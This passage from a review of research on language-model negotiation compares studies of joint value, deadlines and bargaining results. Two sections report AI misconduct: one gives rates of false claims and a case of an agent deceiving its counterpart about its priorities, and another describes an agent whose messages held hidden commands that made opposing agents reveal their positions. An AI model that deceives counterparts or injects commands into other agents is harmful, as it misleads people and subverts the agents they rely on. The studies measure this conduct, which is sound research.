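Some models couldn't complete games with more than two issues, so the researchers used at most two. As a result, no game had both a compatible issue and a pair of issues that the parties could trade, whereas New Recruit has both.

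All of these models are now obsolete, and their scores don't show what current models can do. The study matters because of its method, which tested compatible and opposed issues separately and reported the agreement rate next to the payoff. Readers can therefore tell a model that failed to agree from one that agreed on the wrong option. Cross-play also tested whether a model's results depended on facing a copy of itself.

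### Agents with personalities

Later that year, Noh and Chang (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo ten personalities in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*. Each was high or low on one of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness or openness. In 1,000 games, two agents split $100. In another 500, they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes, which were worth $1, $2 and $3 each to one agent and $3, $2 and $1 to the other. Splitting everything evenly gives each agent $30. If each instead takes all of the item it values most and they split the bananas, each gets $40.

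The agents reached a deal in 64.3 percent of the single-issue games and 89.0 percent of the multi-issue ones. Noh and Chang attribute the increase to the better deals available when agents can trade. Most models in the rental game had agreed less often with a second issue to settle, but the food game was easier. Its instructions told each agent what the items were worth to the other, so the agents had no priorities to discover. An agent could also close the deal by accepting a complete offer, whereas in the rental game the two agents' notes had to match. None of the issues was compatible.

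Davidson and colleagues had also revealed the payoffs in a small test with GPT-3.5. The agreement rate rose only from 40 to 42.5 percent, but the agents in those games had nothing to trade. The two studies together can't show whether Noh and Chang's agents agreed more often because they could trade, because they knew each other's values or because the rules differed.

Agreeable agents earned the most on average because they reached more deals. But when they split $100 with disagreeable agents, the disagreeable agents averaged $67 if they moved first and $59 if they moved second. This advantage was much smaller in the multi-issue games. The personality results are less surprising given that the instructions described an agreeable agent as one that "yields under conflict" and a disagreeable one as "aggressive" and "competitive".

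Agents also turned down money in the final round. Of the 130 multi-issue games that reached this sixth round, 64 ended without a deal, leaving both sides with nothing. An agent maximizing only its own payoff would have accepted any final offer worth more than zero.

### Six parties and one proposer

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had already tested language models on a larger scored game, which they adapted from a classroom exercise called Harborco. In the game, a company that wants to build a sports complex negotiates over five issues with five other parties, including an environmental group and a labor union. There are 720 possible packages. Each party has private scores and a minimum total that it will accept.

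The agents speak 24 times in all, and then the company makes a final proposal. The proposal succeeds if at least five of the six parties get their minimum, including the company and the party that controls the budget. 55 packages meet this standard, so a random proposal would succeed about 8 percent of the time. GPT-4 succeeded in 81 percent of games and satisfied all six parties in 33 percent. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 20 percent.

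GPT-4's success rate depends heavily on the instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions and reported the best, while the other five gave success rates between 15 and 60 percent. Telling the company's agent to be greedy lowered the rate from 81 to 27 percent.

The three issue types are hard to apply to six parties because an issue can be compatible for one pair and opposed for another. For example, the company and the union might want the same option while the environmental group wants the opposite. The success rate also doesn't show whether a failed proposal missed a trade or a shared interest.

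A replication raised a more basic doubt about whether the game tests negotiation at all. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) had the company's agent make its proposal without talking to anyone. With GPT-4o Mini, this lone agent succeeded in nine out of ten games, compared with eight out of ten when six agents negotiated. It could guess much of what the others wanted from the public description, which includes an "Environmental League" worried about dolphins. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 correctly guessed 61 percent of the parties' favorite options before anyone had spoken.

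With a different set of instructions, GPT-4o Mini succeeded in seven out of ten games when six agents negotiated and three out of ten when it worked alone. Conversation may therefore help under some instructions, but ten games in each condition is weak evidence either way.

García and colleagues also found that 62 of the 77 packages they counted as acceptable were Pareto-efficient. The game therefore rewards finding any acceptable deal, whereas New Recruit has thousands of acceptable deals that could be made better for both sides.

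In this game, the software accepts a deal for each party whenever the deal meets that party's minimum, so the parties don't vote. García and colleagues recommended real votes, and *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) later used them in a three-party game. Another party requested a plan that benefited everyone in all 60 games, but the proposer offered one in only 6.

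A second replication, by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found errors in the original scoring code. For example, if the company's last proposal was unreadable, the code used an earlier one, which could count a failed game as a success. The replication also tested a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the previous proposal until it gets its own minimum. This program satisfied all six parties in 47 percent of games, more often than GPT-4 had.

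Newer models came close to solving the basic game, with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeding 95 percent of the time. But Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed between versions of the game. In the basic game, Mistral-Small succeeded 80 percent of the time and GPT-4o Mini 55 percent. In another version, also about a construction project and with the same number of acceptable packages, GPT-4o Mini again succeeded 55 percent of the time, but Mistral-Small never did.

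## How well newer language models create joint value

The rental games of 2024 had at most two issues. By early 2026, language models were negotiating complete job offers, and the best models created more joint value than business students did. Others correctly inferred the other side's preferences but gained little from doing so.

### Job offers and business students

Zhu and colleagues compared 13 models from 2025 with 23 pairs of students near the end of an MBA negotiation course. Both groups played SnyderMed, in which a recruiter and a candidate negotiate issues such as salary, bonuses, starting date, location, job assignment and vacation. Their interests conflict on some issues and coincide on others. Each side knows only its own payoffs and fallback, and they have six rounds of messages to reach an agreement.

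The score is the pair's surplus over their fallbacks as a share of the largest possible surplus. The students averaged 0.874. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.960, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0.953 and xAI's Grok-4 0.943, all significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.800. The other four did not differ significantly from the students.

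Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.5's deals were worth about 0.80, while the students' scores varied much more. The model therefore probably missed the same gain each time. The published scores don't show whether that gain was a trade or a shared interest, because they combine all the issues.

Zhu and colleagues then used two private prompts before each message, one to have the model update a summary of the offers so far and of the other side's likely priorities and limits, and another to have it plan its next move. The table shows six of the models and the average for all 13. The columns for all talks count a failed negotiation as zero because both sides get only their fallbacks.

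| Model | Score, deals only | Deals out of 20 | Score, all talks | With aids: score, deals only | With aids: deals out of 20 | With aids: score, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.970 | 19 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.948 | 18 | 0.85 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 19 | 0.81 | 0.962 | 15 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.903 | 20 | 0.90 |
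| o4-mini-high | 0.780 | 19 | 0.74 | 0.860 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.860 | 12 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.858 | 18.5 | 0.79 | 0.916 | 17.1 | 0.78 |

When only completed deals are counted, six models did significantly better with the aids, and none still did significantly worse than the students. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the aids raise the minimum level of competence. But the number of deals fell from 240 to 222 out of 260, which cancels the average improvement when failed talks count as zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini-high improved on both measures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but far fewer of them. Some failures may have been recording errors, since a deal counts only if both sides record exactly the same terms.

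The summary alone significantly helped 3 of the 12 models tested this way, and the summary and plan together helped 6. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly with the summary alone but not when it also had to plan.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the weak scores. In games between different models, GPT-4.1 reported its own final payoff correctly only 5 percent of the time, and Grok-3 only 15 percent. Grok-3 still created about as much value as the students, while o4-mini-high, which reported its payoff correctly 96 percent of the time, created significantly less.

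Finding joint gains is also different from getting a good share of them. When different models played each other in multi-issue games, Claude Opus 4.5 took 59 percent of the surplus on average, more than any other model. But when two copies of it played each other, they left a fifth of the possible surplus unclaimed.

Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. When they negotiated only a price, GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus. In a job negotiation similar to SnyderMed, with both aids switched on, it took 46 percent, and the difference from an even split could be due to chance. The students received coaching on multi-issue bargaining just before the job negotiation, so the extra issues may not be why they did better.

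### Which models got that far

The 13 models are an unusually capable group. Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models, of which 232 responded reliably enough to use. They ran each of these six times on Site Purchase, where no deal is possible because the buyer insists on complete freedom to use the site and the seller will sell only if its current use continues. Only 149 models walked away every time.

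The next test was six runs of SnyderMed itself. In every run, a model had to agree on identical terms with its copy, respect the scenario's limits and beat both fallbacks. 20 models passed. This is a strict standard, since a model that succeeds in 90 percent of runs would pass all six only about half the time. The team then removed unstable models and near-duplicates and added some newer models.

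Site Purchase tests only one way of recognizing that no deal is possible. A requirement stated in words rules out a deal, so a model can spot the problem without adding up any points. When high fallbacks rule out a deal instead, a model has to compare whole packages with its fallback. Walking away from Site Purchase is weak evidence that a model can make that comparison.

A model can also fail at a simple comparison. According to *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept losing offers when bargaining over a single good, even though it knew what the good was worth to it or cost it. In one negotiation between two copies of the model, a safeguard blocked the trade and both got zero.

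### Knowing what the other side wants

A poor deal can mean that a negotiator misunderstood the other side, or that it understood but bargained badly. To separate the two, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) varied what each side knew in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, model, color and warranty. They drew each side's priorities at random for every negotiation.

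In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The table gives the results of 100 negotiations of each kind. A payoff of 0 is the value of walking away, and 1 is the value of a party's ideal contract.

| Who had the list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Joint payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
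| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller.

The sellers did take in the information. The model writes out its reasoning before each message, and the researchers used another language model to extract its beliefs about the other side from this reasoning. With the list, buyers' beliefs about the seller's five main priorities were more than 70 percent accurate by the middle of the talks. Sellers' beliefs improved more slowly. Agents with the list could copy from it, but the beliefs of agents without one were also more accurate than chance.

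To check whether the agents acted on these beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each new offer moved toward what the agent thought the other side wanted, and whether it also moved toward the agent's own top priorities. A seller who adds an extended warranty and raises the price does both, as in logrolling. But when the agents made a concession, they typically gained nothing on their own priorities, or even did worse on them.

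This measure can miss trades that take several messages, such as when a seller adds the warranty now and gets a higher price two turns later. The final deals are better evidence. Sellers who gave up the car model or interior they preferred got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

Opening offers seemed to matter more than priorities. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price mentioned strongly predicted the final price, while how much either side cared about price predicted it only weakly. If the agents had been trading well, the price would have favored the side that cared more about it.

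In a second experiment, however, giving both sides the list reduced the average distance from the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents left less joint value unclaimed, but the buyers got most of the benefit. The study is stronger evidence that these agents couldn't use information to their own advantage than that they couldn't use it to create value.

The second experiment also tested a simple remedy. Before each offer, agents had to name one term to concede and one to ask for in return. This didn't bring informed agents closer to the frontier, and their failed talks rose from 13 to 20 in 100. That rise could be due to chance, particularly as the failure rate for uninformed agents differed by a similar amount between the two experiments, from 13 in 100 in the first to 5 in 100 in the second. In one example, each side proposed a sensible exchange, but the two exchanges conflicted.

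*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents built on several model families. Agents with private information made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they got no better price.

Replacing the other negotiator with a simulation separates knowledge from skill more precisely. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a programmed opponent with a hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Each model can play the same negotiation under three conditions. In the first, it has to infer these traits from prices and messages. In the second, it also gets the correct probabilities for the traits, based on the negotiation so far. In the third, it is told the traits.

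Any improvement from the first condition to the second measures how much the model loses through poor inference. Improvement from the second to the third measures how much it loses through uncertainty that even perfect reasoning would have left. The remaining gap between the model and a computed best strategy shows how badly it uses the information it has.

Zhang and colleagues found that leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible but differed in how much surplus they captured. Their games involved only price, so they did not test trades across issues. The same design could work in a multi-issue game, with the payoff table as the hidden information.

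### One model with 253 prompts

How an agent bargains depends on its instructions as well as its model. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all used the same model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a rental agreement, a job offer and the price of a chair.

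The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt for warmth and dominance. In the rental and job negotiations, warmer agents earned more points and created more joint value because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warmer agents earned fewer points, and warmth had no significant effect on joint value. Warmth seems to have helped agents avoid an impasse rather than find better trades.

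Dominant agents earned more in completed deals but created less joint value. Vaccaro and colleagues found no interaction between warmth and dominance, although dual concern theory would predict that warmth helps most in firm agents. This is only a rough test of the theory, because a prompt can be dominant in tone without making the agent reluctant to concede.

The prompt with the best overall results made the agent prepare before it started negotiating. The agent had to work out what each item was worth, set its limits, consider the other side's likely priorities and compare strategies. It also had to keep these notes secret. The agent reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. Nobody tested the parts of the prompt separately, so it isn't clear which ones helped. Some of the agent's lead in value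 creation must come from reaching more deals.

Another entrant was best at claiming value because its messages contained hidden commands that made opposing agents reveal their positions. Those agents rated it in the bottom 4 percent. An agent that can't keep its priorities secret faces an extreme form of the negotiator's dilemma, since the other side can learn them without offering anything in return.

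### GPT-4 as a landlord

In *From Overload to Convergence*, 32 people each negotiated with GPT-4 eight times. Without a display estimating what the landlord would accept, people's payoffs fell sharply when the number of issues rose from three to five, and again when it rose from five to seven. The joint payoff did not change significantly.

If the joint payoff did stay steady, GPT-4 gained roughly what the people lost. But a simple sum of points should be several times larger with seven issues than with one, so the researchers must have rescaled it, and the interpretation depends on how they did it. Joint value could also have fallen by too little to detect with 32 people.

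Joint payoffs were higher when people used the display. But everyone negotiated four times without it and then four times with it, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The researchers chose this order because people who used the display first might have applied what they learned from it to the negotiations without it.

GPT-4 was also an old model by then, and it always played the landlord. The experiment had no comparison group facing a human landlord, so it can't show whether the agent or the length of the agenda put people at a disadvantage.

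### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models don't necessarily bargain well for themselves. In October 2026, Tabacof and Joglekar tested Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as sellers in 1,152 negotiations each (*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, 2026). Each contract had seven to ten issues, and the researchers drew both sides' priorities at random. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its own payoff, and −0.3 for no deal.

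Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504. Google's much smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 averaged 0.525 without special training and 0.601 after training that rewarded it for its own payoff. A trained 31-billion-parameter version reached 0.623.

The two trained sellers usually opened with a demanding proposal that covered about 70 percent of the terms. If accepted unchanged, these proposals would have been worth about 0.75 to the seller, and the final deals were worth only about 0.13 less. This fits the Salesforce finding that opening offers have a strong influence, although Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether the openings caused the improvement.

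For the two larger models, 75 to 81 percent of the gains from training came from distributive terms, so the training seems to have taught the sellers mainly to claim value. This split is hard to interpret, though, because a seller who concedes on a car's interior in return for a higher price has made a trade, but the gain is counted under price, a distributive term.

The split doesn't isolate compatible issues either. On the terms that Tabacof and Joglekar call integrative, each side's preferred option is random, so the two sides only sometimes want the same thing.

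*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured the joint surplus that agents achieved when bargaining over supply contracts. The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible surplus, with more capable models achieving more. But they took about three rounds, while perfectly rational agents would have taken 1.25. After subtracting the cost of delay, they kept only 66.2 percent of the surplus, against 96.4 percent for the rational benchmark.

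### How often they lie

Zhu and colleagues gave a language model both sides' private facts and had it count the false claims in each negotiation. Gemini 3 Pro made about 0.40 false claims per message, GPT-5.2 made 0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.32 and Grok-4 made 0.11.

Many models made more false claims when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.50 false claims per message in price bargaining and 0.23 in multi-issue games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargainers rely on claims that are hard to check, such as quotes from other contractors. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, with 0.24 in price bargaining and 0.48 in multi-issue games.

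In multi-issue deals, models that lied more than their opponents also got slightly more of the surplus. A difference of one standard deviation, or 0.575 lies per message, was associated with a share 1.9 percentage points larger. Lying may not have caused this, because an agent that lies more in a particular negotiation may also make tougher demands.

Counting false statements misses some deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two countries negotiate over a river. The researchers instructed Country A's agent to deceive. Irrigation was worth 5 points to Country A and hydropower only 1, but the agent led Country B to think that Country A cared most about hydropower. Hydropower was Country B's top priority, so Country A could present giving it up as a sacrifice. Country A got the higher payoff.

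Country A worded its statements cautiously, so the conversation scored only 0.2 for deception when measured by a count of falsehoods. It scored 0.72 when measured by how far Country B's beliefs had moved from the truth. Measuring beliefs would be better at catching a false concession on a compatible issue, because a negotiator can make one without saying anything false.

### Why the results differ

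The studies measure different things. GPT-5's 0.96 in SnyderMed is a share of the joint surplus, while Claude Sonnet 5's 0.515 as a seller is one side's payoff. In a game with nothing to trade, two equally good bargainers would average 0.5 each even with perfect play. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether information helped the side that had it, which it might not do even when the joint payoff rises.

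Scores also varied between models, from 0.754 to 0.960 in SnyderMed with no aids, so a study of one or two models can easily mislead readers about the rest. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated their work with DeepSeek-R1, neither of which was among the 13 models that played SnyderMed. Yang and Nyarko describe language models as weaker at finding joint gains than at inferring priorities, but the tests they cite for this weakness, by Davidson and colleagues, used much older models.

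Many prompts also tell the agents that good trades exist, a hint that the executives Bazerman questioned lacked. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, the instructions for a version of New Recruit tell the human resources manager that the candidate has different payoffs, and advise conceding on low-value items to win high-value ones. The planning prompt in PieArena gives similar advice, and the prompt in the rental study told GPT-4 to consider trade-offs across all issues.

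Such advice is less useful on compatible issues and could be harmful. The same manager earns 1,800 points for a professional development budget of $2,500 and nothing for a budget of zero. The candidate presumably wants a large budget too. But the instructions describe issues as things to concede or win, which may lead the agent to treat the budget as disputed.

Advice to trade isn't enough, as the failure of the Salesforce template shows. PieArena's aids may have worked better in completed deals because they kept a record of the whole negotiation, including the other side's best offer so far, while the template only required a trade in the next offer.

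Finally, models may have seen some of the exercises before. PieArena adapted its scenarios from MBA courses, and SnyderMed closely resembles New Recruit, whose payoff tables and solutions are online. A model that has read about New Recruit might guess, before anyone mentions location, that the two sides agree on it. Zhu and colleagues point out that bargaining against a live opponent has no fixed answer key. This is a good defense of their rankings, which depend on how the two sides divide the surplus, but a weaker one of the SnyderMed scores, because the same package always has the largest joint payoff.

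Models appeared to do less well in the two studies that drew priorities at random, where they couldn't recall the answer from memory. This is consistent with familiarity helping, but those studies also used different models and measures. A better test would keep the SnyderMed story and reassign the points, as instructors do with New Recruit, perhaps so that the parties disagree about location and want the same starting date. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the new version. Such tests will become more necessary because Zhu and colleagues have published their data, and future models may train on it.

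None of these studies of newer models reports how often agents found the option both sides preferred. The Salesforce data could show this. If every option was equally likely to be a party's favorite, the buyer and seller would have shared a favorite on an average of about 1.5 of the five issues (model, color, interior, warranty and service) in each negotiation. Cosentino and colleagues report who prevailed when the favorites differed, but not whether the agents chose the shared ones.

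GPT-5's completed deals in SnyderMed averaged 96 percent of the possible surplus, so it can't have missed valuable shared interests nearly as often as Li and colleagues' agents missed their compatible issue. But it could have reached that average while missing a shared interest in every deal, if that interest was worth only 2 percent of the surplus.

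## Deadlines and failed deals between language-model agents

PieArena limited its agents to a fixed number of messages. Real negotiations more often end at a fixed time, such as when a contract expires or an offer lapses. Some language models almost always reach a deal under a message limit but rarely do under a time limit.

### What deadlines do to people

People tend to concede late in a negotiation. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Francoise Schoumaker reported in 1988 that agreements in bargaining experiments clustered just before the deadline. Each side has a reason to wait, because the other might give way first. But if both wait, they can run out of time even when many deals would suit both.

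*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier research and found that, on average, people under high time pressure made more concessions, cooperated more and were more likely to reach a deal. Time pressure affected their strategy more near the deadline and in simple negotiations, and less against a tough opponent.

When people can gain by trading across issues, the effect of time pressure depends on whether they are cooperative or individualistic. Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, found that cooperative negotiators did well however little time they had. Individualistic negotiators under high time pressure shared less information and often ended up with a poor deal or none. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) found that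 people in a hurry were less likely to revise their fixed-pie beliefs during the talks, and so made fewer good trades.

In the experiment in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, negotiators did better when they told the other side about their deadline, whether their fallback was strong or weak. People often assume that they should hide it. One likely reason that revealing it helps is that a deadline ends the talks for both sides, so an opponent who knows about it also has to hurry.

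### A job offer against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), by Neil Sehgal, Sharath Chandra Guntuku and Lyle Ungar, had pairs of agents negotiate a seven-issue version of New Recruit. The game's payoff tables contain distributive, integrative and compatible issues.

| Issue | Kind | Options | Manager's points | Candidate's points | Joint, best option |
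|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Distributive | $30,000 to $44,000 | 4,800 to 0 | 0 to 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Location | Distributive | Los Angeles to El Paso | 2,800 to 0 | 0 to 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Starting date | Integrative | 1 August to 1 October | 4,000 to 0 | 0 to 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Vacation | Integrative | 0 to 10 days | 1,200 to 0 | 0 to 4,000 | 4,000 |
| First salary review | Integrative | After 1 year to after 1 month | 1,500 to 0 | 0 to 2,500 | 2,500 |
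| Start of insurance | Integrative | After 3 months to day hired | 225 to 0 | 0 to 900 | 900 |
| Professional development budget | Compatible | $2,500 to $0 | 1,800 to 0 | 3,000 to 0 | 4,800 |
| Total | | | | | 23,800 |

A pair reaches 23,800 points by choosing a 1 August start, ten days of vacation, a review after one month, immediate insurance and the $2,500 budget. Salary and location then only affect how the pair divides the total. Settling every issue at its midpoint would give the pair about 18,100. Of the 5,700-point difference, 2,800 points come from trading the starting date for vacation, 2,150 from the budget, and the rest from the review and the insurance. These last two issues matter more to the candidate, so the manager needs something in return, such as a lower salary.

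Each side gets 4,500 points if they reach no deal. Splitting the difference on every issue gives the manager about 8,000 points and the candidate about 10,100, so even a simple compromise is much better than no deal. By a rough estimate, nearly nine in ten of the 75,000 possible packages are better than no deal for both sides, so almost any failure to agree in this exercise is a mistake.

The pairs had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute, so a 100-word message took 40 seconds. The agents knew this rule but had no clock. In one condition they learned the time limit only at the start, while in the other they also saw the remaining time before each reply, for example "137 seconds left".

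The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Pairs that were told the time limit only once reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4 percent), compared with 97 of 300 (32 percent) for pairs that saw the remaining time. With the longest deadline, the rates were 11 and 56 percent, respectively.

The same model reached a deal 98 to 100 percent of the time when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds. The timed pairs without a countdown sent 6.7 messages on average, so most of them sent enough to have reached a deal. In all five failures under message limits, one agent chose its fallback before the messages ran out.

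The countdown still had an effect without the simulated speaking time. With 30 seconds of real time, pairs reached a deal 1 percent of the time without the countdown and 84 percent of the time with it. With two minutes or more, nearly all pairs agreed either way.

### Were good packages on the table?

The countdown barely changed what the agents proposed. First offers had an average joint payoff of 20,088 points without it and 20,046 with it, and final offers averaged about 19,500 in both conditions. These averages exceed the 18,100 points from splitting everything, which might suggest that the agents were offered good packages but ran out of time to accept one.

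However, a high joint payoff doesn't show that an offer was acceptable. A manager who asks for everything proposes a package worth 19,325 points in total, because the candidate also benefits from the large budget. A candidate who asks for everything proposes one worth 21,000. These two packages average 20,163 points, almost the same as the average first offer. Yet the manager's package gives the candidate 3,000 points and the candidate's gives the manager 1,800, so each side should refuse the other's.

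The agents may therefore have opened by asking for everything they wanted and then moved toward the middle, which would also explain why the joint payoff fell slightly from first offers to final ones. Each agent's payoff from each offer would show whether this happened, but the averages give only the joint payoff.

Acceptance decisions are better evidence that agents turned down good offers. Sehgal and colleagues estimated how the chance of acceptance depended on the deadline, the countdown and the offer's value to the recipient. Showing the remaining time multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.4. Their estimates imply that, with 360 seconds, an agent would accept an offer worth 12,000 points to it about 8 percent of the time without a countdown and about 35 percent of the time with one. Refusing such an offer early can be sensible, since a better one may follow, but it is unwise when time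 is nearly up.

### Telling agents to hurry

An agent might fail to reach a deal in time because it doesn't know how much time has passed, or because it knows but doesn't change its behavior. To separate these explanations, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a message telling agents that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The message didn't say how much time was left, and it appeared before every reply, even early in the talks. Agents reached more deals with this message than with the countdown.

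Agents could also reach deals when something prompted them to hurry, so not knowing the exact time wasn't the only obstacle. But an agent that hurries from the start isn't adapting to a deadline, and it could accept a poor offer with several minutes left. That deal would still count as a success in the closure rate.

In May 2026, the researchers tried two more prompts. One repeated the total time limit before every reply. This raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 40 to 47 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2 to 7 percent for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but lowered it from 19 to 16 percent for GPT-5-mini. All three models reached deals more often with the countdown than with the repeated limit.

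The other prompt told agents to calculate the time left themselves by counting the words so far, dividing by 2.5 to get the seconds elapsed, and subtracting the result from the limit. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit stated once | Agent tracks the time | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
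| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time itself than when it was given the correct time. Perhaps making the estimate drew its attention to the deadline, or it overestimated how much time had passed and hurried. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it tracked the time, and much worse when it did so in a version without simulated speaking time. In that version, with a 300-second limit, it reached a deal in 52 percent of negotiations when it tracked the time and 98 percent when it knew only the limit.

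### Models that talk or think too long

The original experiment covered ten configurations of seven models. The message counts and lengths below come from the condition without a countdown.

| Model | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, remaining time shown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 |
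| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 | 208 |

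The six configurations that averaged 3.3 messages or fewer almost never reached a deal. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent much of their time on private reasoning, so Sehgal and colleagues don't treat these two models' results as a clean test of time awareness.

The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have failed because it lacked bargaining skill. But without reasoning, its messages averaged 208 words, or 83 seconds of speaking time, so it could send only about three messages. A test with a message limit could distinguish long-windedness from poor bargaining, but they report one only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest.

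The models that reached the most deals did not make the most valuable offers. GPT-4.1's final offers had an average joint payoff of about 18,700 points, only slightly more than the two sides would get by splitting everything. GPT-5's averaged more than 21,500. That is more than the two sides would get in total if either one got everything it wanted, so GPT-5 must have found some good trades, but it usually ran out of time before reaching a deal.

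Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached a deal in nearly a third of its negotiations, but that rate is hard to interpret as success. Its final offers averaged only 9,108 points without the countdown and 6,457 with it, while the two fallbacks are worth 9,000 together. These averages include failed talks, and offers with blank terms may have lowered them, so they don't prove that its deals were bad.

### A harder negotiation

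The researchers also tried Rubbermind, in which the head of a start-up hires an animator. It has eight issues, again of all three kinds.

| Issue | Kind | Options | Employer's points | Animator's points | Joint, best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | Distributive | $45 to $75 | 9,000 to 0 | 0 to 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Duties | Distributive | Customer service to animation only | 4,000 to 0 | 0 to 4,000 | 4,000 |
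| Completion date | Integrative | 5 to 35 days | 8,000 to −4,000 | −400 to 2,000 | 7,600 |
| Job title | Integrative | Coder to president | 2,000 to −400 | −4,000 to 8,000 | 7,600 |
| Weekly hours | Integrative | 35 to 5 | 6,000 to 0 | −100 to 500 | 5,900 |
| Advance | Integrative | $0 to $5,000 | 500 to −100 | 0 to 6,000 | 5,900 |
| Starting date | Compatible | 5 to 25 days | 3,500 to −500 | 3,500 to −500 | 7,000 |
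| Hardware and software | Compatible | Full set to none | 1,000 to 0 | 1,000 to 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | | | 49,000 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest never reached a deal without the countdown. With it, its deal rate was 3 percent at 360 seconds, 5 percent at 420 and 4 percent at 480. These rates are too low to show much about how the countdown's effect varies between exercises.

A narrow bargaining zone doesn't seem to be the main reason for these failures. Splitting every issue gives each side 14,500 points, compared with a fallback of 9,000. About two-thirds of the packages are better than no deal for both sides, a smaller share than in New Recruit.

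The prompts also overstate the maximum score, giving it as 38,000 points when each agent's payoff table adds up to only 34,000. An agent using the higher figure would calculate that an even split gives it 38 percent of its maximum instead of 43 percent. This might make it concede slightly less, but it probably doesn't explain a closure rate near zero.

### What the mix of issues adds

A deadline is a harder test when a negotiation mixes distributive, integrative and compatible issues. Agents bargaining only over price can move their offers closer together when time is short, but with seven or eight issues they also have to learn what the other side wants, and every question uses up time.

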